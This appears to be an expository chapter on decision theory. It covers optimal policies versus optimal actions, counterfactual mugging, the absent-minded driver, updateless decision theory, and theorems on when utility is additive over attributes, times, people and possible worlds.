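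This result saves the doctor a lot of work. With twenty tests and three possible actions, the number of policies has about 500,000 digits, but she only needs to compare the three actions for the combination of test results she gets.

The table also shows that the test is worth 92.8 − 88 = 4.8 to her. Under these assumptions, a free test cannot have negative value, because she can always ignore the result. At the clinic where 2 per cent of patients are infected, the test is worth nothing, because she would not treat after either result.

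Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a more general version as well known. This version covers agents who make several decisions in a row and never forget what they knew or did. A plan is optimal for such an agent if and only if the agent never reaches a point where a different plan for the rest of the problem would be better. The "only if" part applies only to points that the plan has some chance of reaching.

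The proof for the doctor relies on three conditions:

- The probabilities of worlds and observations do not depend on the policy.
- What the agent would do after an observation makes a difference only if that observation occurs.
- The agent weighs worlds by expectation, so that the value of a policy is a sum over them.

People with Allais preferences break the condition about expectation. In that example, they preferred $2,500 on 33 of 100 tickets to $2,400 on 34. Suppose they first learn whether their ticket is among the 34 and can choose the prize afterwards. In advance, they plan to go for the $2,500. But once they know their ticket is among the 34, they can have $2,400 for certain, and someone who likes certainty may now take it. The reason is that certainty has a value for them that belongs to the gamble as a whole, so it doesn't divide into a separate amount for each observation. (Whether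 it is reasonable to weigh worlds by a sum in the first place depends on whether the value of what happens in one world may depend on what would have happened in another.)

Newcomb's problem violates the condition about probabilities if both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if she predicts that you would leave the $1,000 in the small box when you see the million. If she is right 99 per cent of the time, a policy of taking the $1,000 only when the large box is empty is worth $990,010. A policy of always taking everything is worth $11,000. Yet if you see the million, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. The best action after the observation isn't part of the best policy, because the policy affects how likely you are to see a full box.

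### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case where an action matters even if the observation that calls for it never occurs. Omega, a reliable predictor that you know to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts you would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks you for the $100.

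Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After you update on heads, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. If your utility is proportional to money, the value of a policy is

V(π) = ½ · U(heads, π(heads)) + ½ · U(tails, π(heads)).

In the doctor's problem, each term depended only on the action for that term's observation. Here, the action for heads also appears in the term for tails. Updating on heads removes the tails term, which contains the whole benefit of paying.

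Nesov rules out the usual ways around this. You hear about the game only after the coin has landed, so you can't sign a contract beforehand that would cost you $1,000 for refusing to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn you a reputation. Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse, because once they know the coin landed heads, paying neither causes nor indicates any gain. But *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference entry, points out that both would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss.

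A commenter on Nesov's post argues for paying by imagining that the coin had landed tails. Omega would then have told a refuser that they get no prize because they would have refused to pay on heads. The refuser would have wished to be someone who pays, which requires paying when the coin lands heads.

Another reader offers a more familiar case. A company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and comes to your house with only two tickets left, one of which must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. When he asks for his $100 back, many people would feel they owe him. The two cases have the same odds and stakes, but a third reader points out that paying Bob also maintains a friendship and encourages him to do similar favours. To the extent that we would pay Bob for these reasons, we are responding to future benefits that Omega's game doesn't offer.

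### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also make the best plan differ from the best action. Suppose you see a coin land. On heads, you can take $2 at once or wait. On tails, you have to wait. If you wait, you forget what you saw, then guess how the coin fell and win $3 if you are right. The best plan is to take the $2 on heads and otherwise guess tails, which is worth $2.50 on average. Yet if you see heads, you would rather wait and guess heads for $3. Because you will have forgotten the coin, you must make the same guess on heads as on tails, so a plan to guess heads would lose the $3 on tails.

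In Piccione and Rubinstein's main example, a driver leaves a bar late at night and heads home on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

If the driver has to choose a single action for every intersection, he should always continue and get 1, since always exiting gets him 0. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, the value of his plan is

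4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

Now suppose he reaches an intersection. Over 300 such trips he would reach the first intersection 300 times and the second 200 times, so he believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. If he recalculates p for the rest of the trip using this belief, the value of the plan is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

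which is highest when p is 1/3. He wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would reach an intersection. The only plan he would not want to change continues with probability 4/9. In advance, that plan is worth only about 1.19.

This breaks the condition that worlds and observations don't depend on the policy, since a driver who is more likely to continue is also more likely to be at the second intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein note that "being at the second intersection" therefore isn't a state in Savage's sense. A reader of Wei Dai's post on the problem points out that the recalculation also counts some payoffs twice. If we adjust the belief to fit each p, the average payoff per intersection reached is

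(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p).

The numerator is twice the value of the plan. The denominator is the average number of intersections the driver reaches, so dividing by it favours plans that reach fewer intersections. The formula is right for someone who places a separate bet at each intersection, but the driver gets only one payoff per trip.

The conflict disappears if the driver decides only about the turn in front of him and assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. Exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first intersection, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, so continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two are equal, so he has no reason to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan passes this test. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry also conclude that planning and acting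 involve different considerations but that there is no paradox.

A plan can pass the test without being the best one. Two choices may each be right given the other, even though changing both would be better. Wei Dai (2009), in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, notes that if the driver can't choose at random, no plan passes Aumann, Hart and Perry's version of the test, although always continuing is still the best plan available.

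The driver's belief of 0.6 also requires an extension of Bayes' rule, because he can make the same observation twice on one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein get this number by counting visits. They also consider dividing the probability of each trip equally among its intersections, which gives 2/3. This second rule can lead you to accept a losing bet. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and offers you a bet once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and you forget each offer. Under this rule, you give heads a probability of ½ at each offer, so you accept a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. But because you take it twice on tails, you are as likely to lose $2 as to win $1.10. Piccione and Rubinstein say that both rules are reasonable and leave open which is right.

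### Deciding without updating

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) proposes an agent that never updates its probabilities. The agent is a computer program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an action. Possible universes are also programs, and some of them contain the agent. The agent works out how each universe would unfold under each action it could return for its present input. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility across all the universes, weighted by its original probabilities. This approach became known as updateless decision theory.

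An updateless doctor still responds to the test. After a positive result, she includes the worlds with a negative result in her calculation, but her choice makes no difference to them. If she would not treat after a negative result, those worlds add 64 to the value of both options. Treating is then worth 28.8 + 64 = 92.8 and not treating is worth 16 + 64 = 80, so she treats. She does not have to set the probability of the negative-result worlds to zero or rescale the rest.

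Wei Dai illustrates the same point with an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. An agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn and gets a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Without updating, the agent looks for the rule that would score best on average over all possible orders of the balls. That rule is to assign red a probability equal to the share of red balls left in the urn, which is the same probability that Bayes' rule gives.

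In counterfactual mugging, the other worlds add different amounts to the two options, because Omega's prediction in the tails world depends on what the agent does on heads. The agent therefore pays, even if Omega isn't very accurate. Suppose that choosing to pay raises the probability of a prediction of "pay" by d. Paying is better if ½ × $10,000 × d is more than ½ × $100, which means d must be more than 1 percentage point. Omega only has to be right more than 50.5 per cent of the time for this to hold.

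If the weights express how much an agent cares about each world, the agent pays because it can still help the tails world, whereas the doctor could no longer help patients in worlds with a different test result. *Another attempt to explain UDT* similarly suggests that until you learn which of your copies you are, you can act as if you were all of them at once.

Wei Dai's first version has a flaw that appears when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and another sees 2, and both get a prize if one of them picks A and the other picks B. If each copy considers only its own input, the situation looks the same to both, and they may both pick A. Wei Dai's later version instead chooses a complete policy, such as "A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2". Both copies do this calculation in the same way, so they arrive at the same policy and win. McAllister (2011), in *Wei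 Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f in this version as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E is a complete history of all the possible universes and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f. This is the earlier formula for the value of a policy, with M(f, E) in place of P(w | policy). It doesn't assume that the probabilities are independent of the policy, or that an action matters only where its observation occurs. If both assumptions hold, the agent makes the same choices as one that updates.

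Under the theory, the absent-minded driver should also continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection. But he never considers how likely he is to be at the first one, which Wei Dai finds unsatisfying in an account of how someone should reason. The theory barely explains where M comes from. Wei Dai relies on a "mathematical intuition" to produce it by estimating what would follow if the program returned a given output, so the theory has the same difficulty with impossible suppositions as functional decision theory.

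### The case for updating

An agent who refuses to pay Omega can agree that paying was the better policy before the coin toss. She now knows that the coin landed heads, and in the only world there is, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. She has changed her mind because she has learned something, which is normally a good reason. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* similarly argues that it is rational to take both transparent boxes, even though people who take only one usually end up richer.

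A symmetrical version of Omega's game seems to count against her. Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gets $9,900 for certain, while someone who always refuses gets nothing, so she can't defend refusing as the choice that works out better in the actual world.

But an agent can update and still pay in this game. An evidential agent who sees heads knows that she would reason the same way on tails, so her paying now is good evidence that she would have paid on tails, and that she will get the $10,000. A causal agent who updates refuses, because paying now doesn't cause Omega to predict anything about tails. So the symmetrical game is a better argument against the causal reading of P(w | a) than against updating.

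A more serious problem is that the updateless agent depends on its original prior forever. A reader of Nesov's post imagines No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability q and otherwise play Omega's game. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. An agent that began with q at 0.5 would refuse to pay even after meeting Omega. Another reader objects that it seems obviously wrong to use an old prior when you have a better-informed posterior.

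Early mistakes can also become permanent. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a tyrant rules the world. The tyrant can predict the agent's whole policy, and will reduce utility by 1,000,000 if the agent would break some pointless rule even in a world without him. If there is no tyrant, breaking the rule gains 100. The expected utility of a policy of breaking it is 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000,000, or about −900. An updateless agent would therefore obey the rule for its whole life, even after overwhelming evidence that there is no tyrant, while an agent that updates would eventually disregard him. Someone who trusts the original prior completely would accept lifelong obedience, but few people trust their earliest opinions that much.

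*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that paying Omega is best understood as cooperating with one's past self, and that this need not be made part of a theory of rational decision. An agent could then update her beliefs as usual and still have a reason to pay, just as someone has a reason to keep a promise after it becomes inconvenient. This works well if she actually adopted a plan before the toss. In Nesov's version, however, her past self had never heard of Omega, so she would have to honour an agreement she never made but would have made if asked.

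## When utility is a sum over components

So far, every formula for the value of an action or policy has been a sum with one term for each world. The doctor's utilities are sums too, because she subtracts 10 for side effects whether her patient ends up well or ill. Adding terms like this assumes that each part's contribution doesn't depend on the other parts, which isn't true of every agent or every way of dividing things into parts.

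In *Separability*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz shows how a careless sum goes wrong. Someone comparing two flats gives the small central one 2 points for location, −1 for size and −3 for rent, a total of −2. The larger suburban flat gets −2, 3 and −1, a total of 0, so it wins. If they add rows for a short commute and for getting up later, and give the central flat 1 point and the suburban flat −1 in each, the totals become 0 and −2, and the central flat wins. But a short commute and getting up later are part of what makes the location good, so the longer list counts location more than once. By contrast, it is reasonable to score location and rent separately, even though they may be closely correlated.

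Utility is additive over n components if

U(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ),

where each function Vᵢ assigns a number, which Schwarz calls a subvalue, to each value of one component. A subvalue is not a desirability in Jeffrey's sense. Hearing that you will live in a flat of 200 square metres may be bad news, because it suggests a ruinous rent. The subvalue of that size holds rent and location fixed, so it doesn't depend on your beliefs. Additive utility is also easy to store. For ten yes-or-no components, 20 subvalues replace 1,024 utilities.

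### Weak and strong separability

Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of options that differ in only one component never depends on the other components. They are strongly separable if the ranking of options that differ in any number of components never depends on the components they share.

Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* describes a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle if she has petrol for the week, but not if she has none. We can add numbers to make her preferences weakly separable. Suppose a bicycle is worth 3 to her, and a car and petrol are worth 1 each because she can sell what she doesn't use. Having both the car and petrol adds another 4.

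| | With petrol | Without petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Car only | 6 | 1 |
| Bicycle only | 4 | 3 |

She prefers having any one of these things to not having it, whatever else she has, so her preferences are weakly separable. But her choice between "car and no bicycle" and "bicycle and no car" depends on whether she has petrol, which is the same in both options. Her preferences are therefore not strongly separable, and no additive utility function can represent them, because the term for petrol would cancel out when the two options are compared.

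Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, also requires the ranking of the parts by themselves to agree with the ranking of the wholes that contain them. For example, someone may prefer one dash of pepper to two when tasting pepper by itself, but prefer two dashes on any salad. Anyone who predicted the salad preference from the person's taste for pepper alone would be wrong, even though that preference is the same for every salad. Weirich wants to use separability to simplify decisions, so we must be able to rank the parts without ranking the wholes first.

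### Debreu's theorem

An additive utility function always produces strongly separable preferences. In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu proved the converse, that strongly separable preferences have an additive representation, for preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous. His result also requires that at least three components matter to the agent and that each component can vary over a range without gaps, as size and rent do.

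We can see why by measuring someone's preferences over flats. We use a rise in rent from £500 to £550 as the unit. Suppose 5 extra square metres make up for this rise in a flat of 40 square metres, and 7 extra make up for it in a flat of 45. The sizes 40, 45 and 52 are then equally spaced on the person's scale of value. Suppose moving from 6 to 4 kilometres from the centre also makes up for the rise, so it is one step on the scale for location. By strong separability, the steps in size are the same at every location, and the step in location is the same at every size.

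The scales for size and location must also agree with each other. A flat of 52 square metres 6 kilometres out at £550 is exactly as good as one of 45 square metres 6 kilometres out at £500, because the step in size makes up for the higher rent. A flat of 45 square metres 4 kilometres out at £550 is also exactly as good as the £500 flat, because the step in location makes up for the same increase. The person is therefore indifferent between the two £550 flats, and by strong separability would remain so if both had any other rent. So one step in size is worth one step in location. We can number the steps and add them up, and continuity lets us make them as small as we like.

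This argument used a third component, rent, to compare size with location. When only two components matter, there is no third, and strong separability requires no more than weak separability. Debreu's theorem then needs a further condition, double cancellation. If (x₁, x₂) is at least as good as (y₁, y₂), and (y₁, z₂) is at least as good as (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) must be at least as good as (z₁, y₂). Additive utility satisfies this condition because the terms for y₁ and x₂ cancel when we add the first two inequalities.

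Bergstrom shows that the utility function U = x + y + xy² violates double cancellation, even though more of either good is always better. The pairs (1, 1) and (3, 0) both have a utility of 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both have a utility of 17. Double cancellation would then make (1, 2) and (8, 0) equally good, but their utilities are 7 and 8.

Debreu's own proof, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, republished in 2013), relies on a result about three families of parallel lines in a plane. With two components, we can draw horizontal lines, vertical lines and indifference curves. An indifference curve joins options that the agent finds equally good. Preferences are additive if we can stretch the two axes until the indifference curves are all straight and parallel.

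Debreu's subvalues are nearly unique. Any other additive representation of the same preferences replaces each Vᵢ with aVᵢ + bᵢ, where a is positive and the same for every component. We can therefore compare differences in utility without offering the agent any lotteries.

Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, notes that the exact conditions for additivity with finitely many options form an infinite list, with no straightforward way to test them. Assuming continuity as a background condition avoids that list, but it can affect which preferences the theorem allows. Wakker mentions an example in which observed preferences are consistent with each condition separately but not with all of them together.

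The agent must also rank every combination of components, including impossible ones. This is the rectangular field assumption, which caused the problem with lemonade and cocoa in Savage's theory. *The Separability Theorems* (2017), a chapter of Broome's book *Weighing Goods*, warns that the published proofs depend on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts.

### Overlapping groups

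Strong separability requires every group of components to be separable, meaning that the agent's preferences over the components in the group don't depend on the rest. Ten components form 1,022 groups that leave at least one component out, but the economist W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that far fewer checks are enough. If two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, their union and intersection are also separable. The part of each group outside the other is separable too, as are these two parts taken together.

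For example, suppose someone's preferences over size and location don't depend on rent, and their preferences over location and rent don't depend on size. By Gorman's theorem, their preferences over size and rent can't depend on location. Two checks are therefore enough to establish strong separability for three components, and checking nine overlapping pairs is enough for ten.

*Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where Gorman's theorem fails because the groups are separable only in a looser sense. Roughly, a preference can become indifference when other components change, but it can't reverse. For example, a commuter who can't sell petrol wants it if she has a car and is indifferent to it otherwise.

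### Sums that survive risk

Debreu's theorem concerns choices among sure outcomes, where only the order of utilities matters. Suppose someone has x units of one good and y of another, at least one of each, and values the combination at U = xy. The sum log x + log y ranks all sure outcomes in the same order, so it represents this person's choices among them equally well.

Taking the logarithm of U = xy gives an additive function, log x + log y, that ranks certain outcomes the same way but can rank lotteries differently, so it represents different preferences. Under U = xy, an even chance of (1, 1) or (3, 3) has an expected utility of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, while an even chance of (1, 3) or (3, 1) has an expected utility of 3. Someone who maximises the expected value of xy therefore prefers the first lottery, while someone who maximises the expected value of log x + log y is indifferent, because both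 lotteries have an expected value of log 3.

In 1965, Peter Fishburn showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions has an additive utility function if and only if it is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each value of each component the same probability. In both lotteries above, x is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and so is y. The lotteries differ only in which amounts occur together, and that doesn't affect expected utility if utility is additive.

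The doctor passes this test. Suppose she can choose between two lotteries for her patient. The first gives an even chance of being well without side effects or ill with them, worth (100 − 10)/2 = 45. The second gives an even chance of being well with side effects or ill without them, worth (90 + 0)/2 = 45. A second doctor who thought it especially cruel to add side effects to an illness would prefer the second lottery. She couldn't simply subtract 10 for side effects in every case, although she might rank the four certain outcomes as the first doctor does.

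There are two ways to measure utility, using trade-offs between components or using lotteries. Each gives a scale that is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, but the two scales can disagree. For the person with U = xy, the trade-off scale gives an increase in x from 1 to 3 the same value whatever y is. On the lottery scale, the same increase is worth 2 when y is 1 and 6 when y is 3. Bergstrom asks in his lecture notes what it would mean for the two scales to be the same, and how they could fail to be. To make decisions under uncertainty, the doctor has to average the numbers from the lottery scale.

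Utility independence is a useful case between a sum and an arbitrary function. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, calls a component utility independent if preferences among lotteries over it don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. Ordinary separability requires this only for sure outcomes. For example, U = (x + y)² ranks sure outcomes in the same order as x + y. If y is 0, an even chance of x = 0 or x = 4 has an expected utility of 8, more than the 6.25 from having x = 2.5 for certain. If y is 10, the lottery has an expected utility of 148 and the sure amount gives 156.25, so the preference reverses.

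Now suppose that each of two components is utility independent of the other. Set the utility of the worst combination to 0, and let u₁(x) and u₂(y) be the utilities when the other component is at its worst level. Changing y can then only shift and stretch the utility of x, and changing x can only do the same to the utility of y:

U(x, y) = u₂(y) + g(y) · u₁(x) = u₁(x) + h(x) · u₂(y).

Rearranging gives

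(g(y) − 1)/u₂(y) = (h(x) − 1)/u₁(x)

wherever u₁ and u₂ are not 0. The left side doesn't depend on x and the right side doesn't depend on y, so both must equal some constant k. Therefore

U = u₁ + u₂ + k · u₁ · u₂.

If k is 0, this is a sum. If k is positive, the agent prefers lotteries in which good levels of the two components occur together, and if k is negative, it prefers them to occur apart. The person with U = xy has a k of 1, since u₁ = x − 1 and u₂ = y − 1 give U = xy − 1, and subtracting 1 makes no difference to their choices. With more components, the multiplicative form is

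1 + kU = (1 + ku₁)(1 + ku₂) … (1 + kuₙ).

Keeney also proves that Gorman's result about overlapping groups holds for utility independence.

### Attributes and times

Left and right shoes are a simple case where no sum works. Suppose someone cares only about having a pair, so that one shoe alone is worth no more than none. Adding a left shoe without a right one then leaves utility unchanged, so in a sum the left shoe must have a subvalue of 0. But then adding it to a right shoe would also add nothing. Rescaling doesn't help, because the preferences aren't even weakly separable. Listing pairs as a single component solves the problem.

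Schwarz suggests that separability may be a test of whether we have listed the right components. If someone wants happiness for its own sake, more happiness should always be an improvement when everything else they care about stays the same. If it isn't, the list omits or misdescribes something they care about. Revising the list in response is a good way to find out what people want, but like redescribing the outcomes in the Allais problem, it means that separability rules out few preferences.

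Points in time can also be components. The economist Tjalling Koopmans published conditions in 1960 under which the value of a sequence of days takes a particularly simple form. One condition is stationarity. If someone prefers one sequence to another, they must still prefer it when we delay both by a day and put the same new first day in front of each. Together with additivity, this gives

U = V(x₁) + δ · V(x₂) + δ² · V(x₃) + …,

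where δ is a positive number. If δ is less than 1, the person values good things less the later they come.

The proof uses the uniqueness of additive utility. Delaying the sequences replaces the subvalue functions V₁, V₂, … with V₂, V₃, …, and stationarity requires both lists to rank the sequences the same way. Each function must therefore be the same multiple δ of the one before it, apart from additive constants, which don't affect the ranking.

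People often violate stationarity. Suppose someone prefers 10 units of pleasure today to 11 tomorrow, but prefers 11 in five days to 10 in four. If V is proportional to pleasure, the first preference requires δ to be less than 10/11 and the second requires it to be greater. If they still prefer 10 units today to 11 tomorrow when the fourth day comes, they will want to change their plan and take the 10. Schwarz cites evidence that such changes are common, as when people plan to eat well tomorrow but choose a burger today.

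Other violations look sensible. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, an essay on a philosophy blog, gives the example of someone who prefers a glass of wine to water before bed, but not after a bottle of vodka. Someone might also want wine now and then, but never two days in a row. The essay adds that Koopmans himself doubted that the discounted sum describes what people value.

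We can restore the sum by including the previous day in each day's description. "Wine after a day without wine" can then have a positive subvalue and "wine after a day with wine" a negative one. However, these components no longer combine freely, because a day described as "after a day with wine" can't follow a day without wine. The agent may still have an additive utility function, but Debreu's theorem no longer guarantees one, because it requires every combination of components to be possible.

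Even if a sum over times represents someone's preferences among sure sequences, its expected value may not represent their preferences among lotteries. Suppose someone wants to avoid having only bad years. They prefer a lottery with an even chance of a good year then a bad one, or a bad year then a good one, to a lottery with an even chance of two good years or two bad ones. Each year is equally likely to be good or bad in both lotteries, so Fishburn's condition requires indifference. This person's preference violates that condition, even if their preferences among sure sequences satisfy all of Koopmans's conditions.

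### People

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used lotteries to argue that the goodness of a situation is the sum of the utilities of the people in it, once we have chosen a suitable unit for each person. This follows from two assumptions. The first is that each person's preferences and the ranking of situations by overall goodness all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The second is the Pareto condition, which says that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, they are equally good, and if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is better.

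The theorem leaves little room for a preference for equality. Suppose two people can have utilities of (10, 10), (20, 0) or (0, 20), and the last two are equally good overall. A fair coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of 10, so both are indifferent between the toss and (10, 10). By the Pareto condition, the toss is then as good as (10, 10). But a toss between two equally good situations is also as good as either one, so (20, 0) must be as good as (10, 10). The Pareto condition plays the same role here as Fishburn's condition, because it makes the overall ranking depend only on each person's own prospects and not on how those prospects are correlated.

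Schwarz points out that someone who thinks equal distributions are better has to reject one of these assumptions. If they keep expected utility, they must say that the toss is worse than (10, 10), although nobody prefers (10, 10). Many people would also reject the Pareto condition because they think violating someone's rights can make a situation worse even if everyone is indifferent to the violation. The theorem also doesn't determine the units, so weighing one person's pain against another's requires some further way of comparing them.

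The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility to overall goodness. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients, Ann and Bob. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, but tossing a coin seems better than either, because it gives both patients a chance. Harsanyi's assumptions rule this out, since they imply that a toss between two equally good results is only as good as either result.

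Broome replies that unfairness harms the person who is passed over. "Bob gets nothing after losing a fair toss" is then better for Bob than "Bob gets nothing because the doctor picked Ann", so tossing can be better than choosing without violating expected utility. This also explains why the doctor shouldn't toss the coin again when it favours Ann. If only who got the drug mattered, a doctor who preferred tossing to choosing would have reason to toss again each time. The reply is convincing, but it means that what happens to Bob if the coin lands heads includes the chance he had of it landing tails. As with the wine, we restore the sum by describing one component partly in terms of another.

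### Worlds

The components can also be what happens in each possible world. An act then has one component for each of Savage's states, and the sure-thing principle is strong separability under another name, as Wakker notes. Groups of states play the role of groups of goods. If at least three states matter, and the other conditions of Debreu's theorem hold, the value of an act f is

V(f) = Σ V_s(f(s)),

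with a separate subvalue function V_s for each state.

This formula doesn't contain probabilities. To separate each term into belief and value, writing V_s(x) as P(s) · U(x), we need a further condition that makes trade-offs between outcomes the same in every state. Wakker uses a condition of this kind. Without it, utilities may depend on the state, and people with different beliefs can make the same choices, as the two doctors did.

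The Allais choices violate the first of these assumptions. If we divide the 100 tickets into three groups, the options look like this:

| Option | 33 tickets | 1 ticket | 66 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,500 | $0 | $2,400 |
| C | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| D | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. A and B have the same last column, as do C and D, and in the first two columns A matches C and B matches D. Strong separability therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. This holds even if the value of money varies with the ticket, because the subvalues for the last column still cancel. People with these preferences can satisfy weak separability, since they may always want more money on any given ticket. Like the commuter deciding between a car and a bicycle, they let something the options share affect how they trade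 the other components against each other.

Besides redescribing the outcomes, a defender of strong separability can argue that people with these preferences may lose money for nothing, because their preference changes when they learn that their ticket is among the first 34. Suppose someone holds C and pays a penny to exchange it for D. If their ticket is among the 34, they pay another penny to change back. If it isn't, they win nothing with either C or D and have wasted the first penny. In both cases, they would have done better to keep C.

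Scott Garrabrant, who proposed caring about worlds in proportion to their simplicity, argues that this kind of reasoning works only against an agent that stops caring about worlds its observations have ruled out. An agent that still counts those worlds would keep D after learning that its ticket is among the 34. C doesn't look like a certain prize to this agent, because it also considers the 66 tickets that would have won nothing. It pays one penny for the option it preferred all along and never changes back. Garrabrant says that every argument he knows for expected utility assumes or implies that an agent discards the worlds it has ruled out. He sees no good reason for an agent that keeps counting them to accept independence.

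An agent whose preferences violate independence need not be inconsistent over time. If it chooses one policy at the start and follows it, it has no later preferences that could conflict with that policy. It could rank the lotteries that its policies produce in any complete and transitive order and pick the best one. A participant in the discussion of Garrabrant's argument adds that this agent makes only one decision, so it has no other decision to be consistent with. To test its consistency, we would have to ask what it would have chosen if some of its policies had been unavailable.

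An agent that keeps counting unobserved worlds can still add up its utilities over all worlds. The updateless doctor did this, and so does an agent who pays in counterfactual mugging. Paying doesn't violate independence, even though the better gamble includes losing $100 where the other includes losing nothing. Independence applies only if the two gambles share the tails outcome, and they don't, because Omega's prize depends on whether the agent would pay.

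Garrabrant's objection also doesn't affect every argument for independence. In 1952 the economist Paul Samuelson defended independence on the ground that only one of the possible outcomes will happen. A left shoe makes a right shoe more useful because someone can wear both, but a prize on one ticket can't make a prize on another more useful, since at most one ticket wins. This argument is about the plan itself and makes no assumption about what the agent will do after an observation. It gives a good reason to treat worlds differently from shoes, days and people. Someone who values certainty for its own sake will still reject it, and someone concerned with fairness may too, unless the outcomes are defined to include certainty and fairness.

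Samuelson's argument is weaker if all the worlds are real. In a comment on the blog essay about quantum mechanics, a reader recalls an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs on some branch of the universe. Elga imagines someone who prefers being an astronaut to being a philosopher, but would most like to be an astronaut on one branch and a philosopher on another. The career they want on each branch depends on which one they have on the other, so their preferences aren't even weakly separable. The reader thinks the philosopher David Wallace would call this wish incoherent because no physical process could satisfy it, but expects this answer to be controversial.

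### Utility over combined outcomes

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes online as cousin_it, proposes a theory general enough to include Elga's example. Slepnev's agent has a utility function over combined outcomes, each specifying what happens in every possible world, and it has no probabilities. Each policy leads to one combined outcome, and the agent chooses the policy whose combined outcome has the highest utility. In counterfactual mugging, it compares "lose $100 on heads and win $10,000 on tails" with "nothing on heads and nothing on tails". Like the updateless agent, it doesn't update on how the coin lands.

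Expected utility is the special case in which the utility of a combined outcome is Σ P(w) · U(w). Suppose the doctor divides worlds into four groups, by whether the patient has an infection and whether the test is positive. If the patient can end up in four conditions in each group, there are 4⁴ = 256 combined outcomes, and the doctor may need a separate utility for each. If the worlds are strongly separable and have an additive representation, she needs only 16 subvalues, one for each condition in each group. If each subvalue is also a probability times a utility that doesn't vary with the world, she needs only four probabilities and four utilities.

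If the doctor's utility were not a sum, she might also have to compare complete policies instead of deciding one observation at a time. This gives her a practical reason to hope that her values are additive, but it doesn't show that they should be.

Slepnev doesn't think every preference across worlds is sensible. Suppose Zeus tells someone that cows have feelings, and they conclude that eating cows would have been wrong even if Zeus had said the opposite. Slepnev finds this irrational if Zeus's answer settles the matter. If the answer came from a machine that might have made a mistake, the conclusion would be reasonable, but ordinary uncertainty about whether cows have feelings could explain it, without the person caring about what happens in a world where cows feel nothing. A utility function over combined outcomes can represent both attitudes, so a theory that excludes the one Slepnev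 rejects needs a further condition on how worlds may interact.

Slepnev also claims that if two such agents with utility functions U and V merge so that neither could gain without the other losing, the merged agent must maximise aU + bV for some weights a and b. As in Harsanyi's theorem, nothing in the theory determines the weights. The claim also fails without a further assumption. Suppose only three combined outcomes are possible, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to the two agents. The merged agent could choose (4, 4), since any other outcome would be worse for one of the two. But (4, 4) doesn't maximise aU + bV for any positive weights, because the larger weight times 10 is always more than 4a + 4b. If the agents could toss a coin between the first two outcomes and valued the toss at its average, each would value it at 5 and prefer it to (4, 4). But valuing the toss at its average is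 part of the expected utility theory that the proposal was meant to do without.

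## Caring about the act itself

Most of the components so far were results, such as a patient's health, the rent of a flat or a prize. People can also care about what they do to bring about a result. One person refuses to lie, whatever the consequences. Another wants to choose her own career, even if her parents would choose a better one. Twitch-bot is the extreme case, since it values only its own movement.

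Someone who objects to lying itself will still refuse to lie after thinking through every effect of the lie, so preferences like this are more than habits.

### Agents that value their own acts

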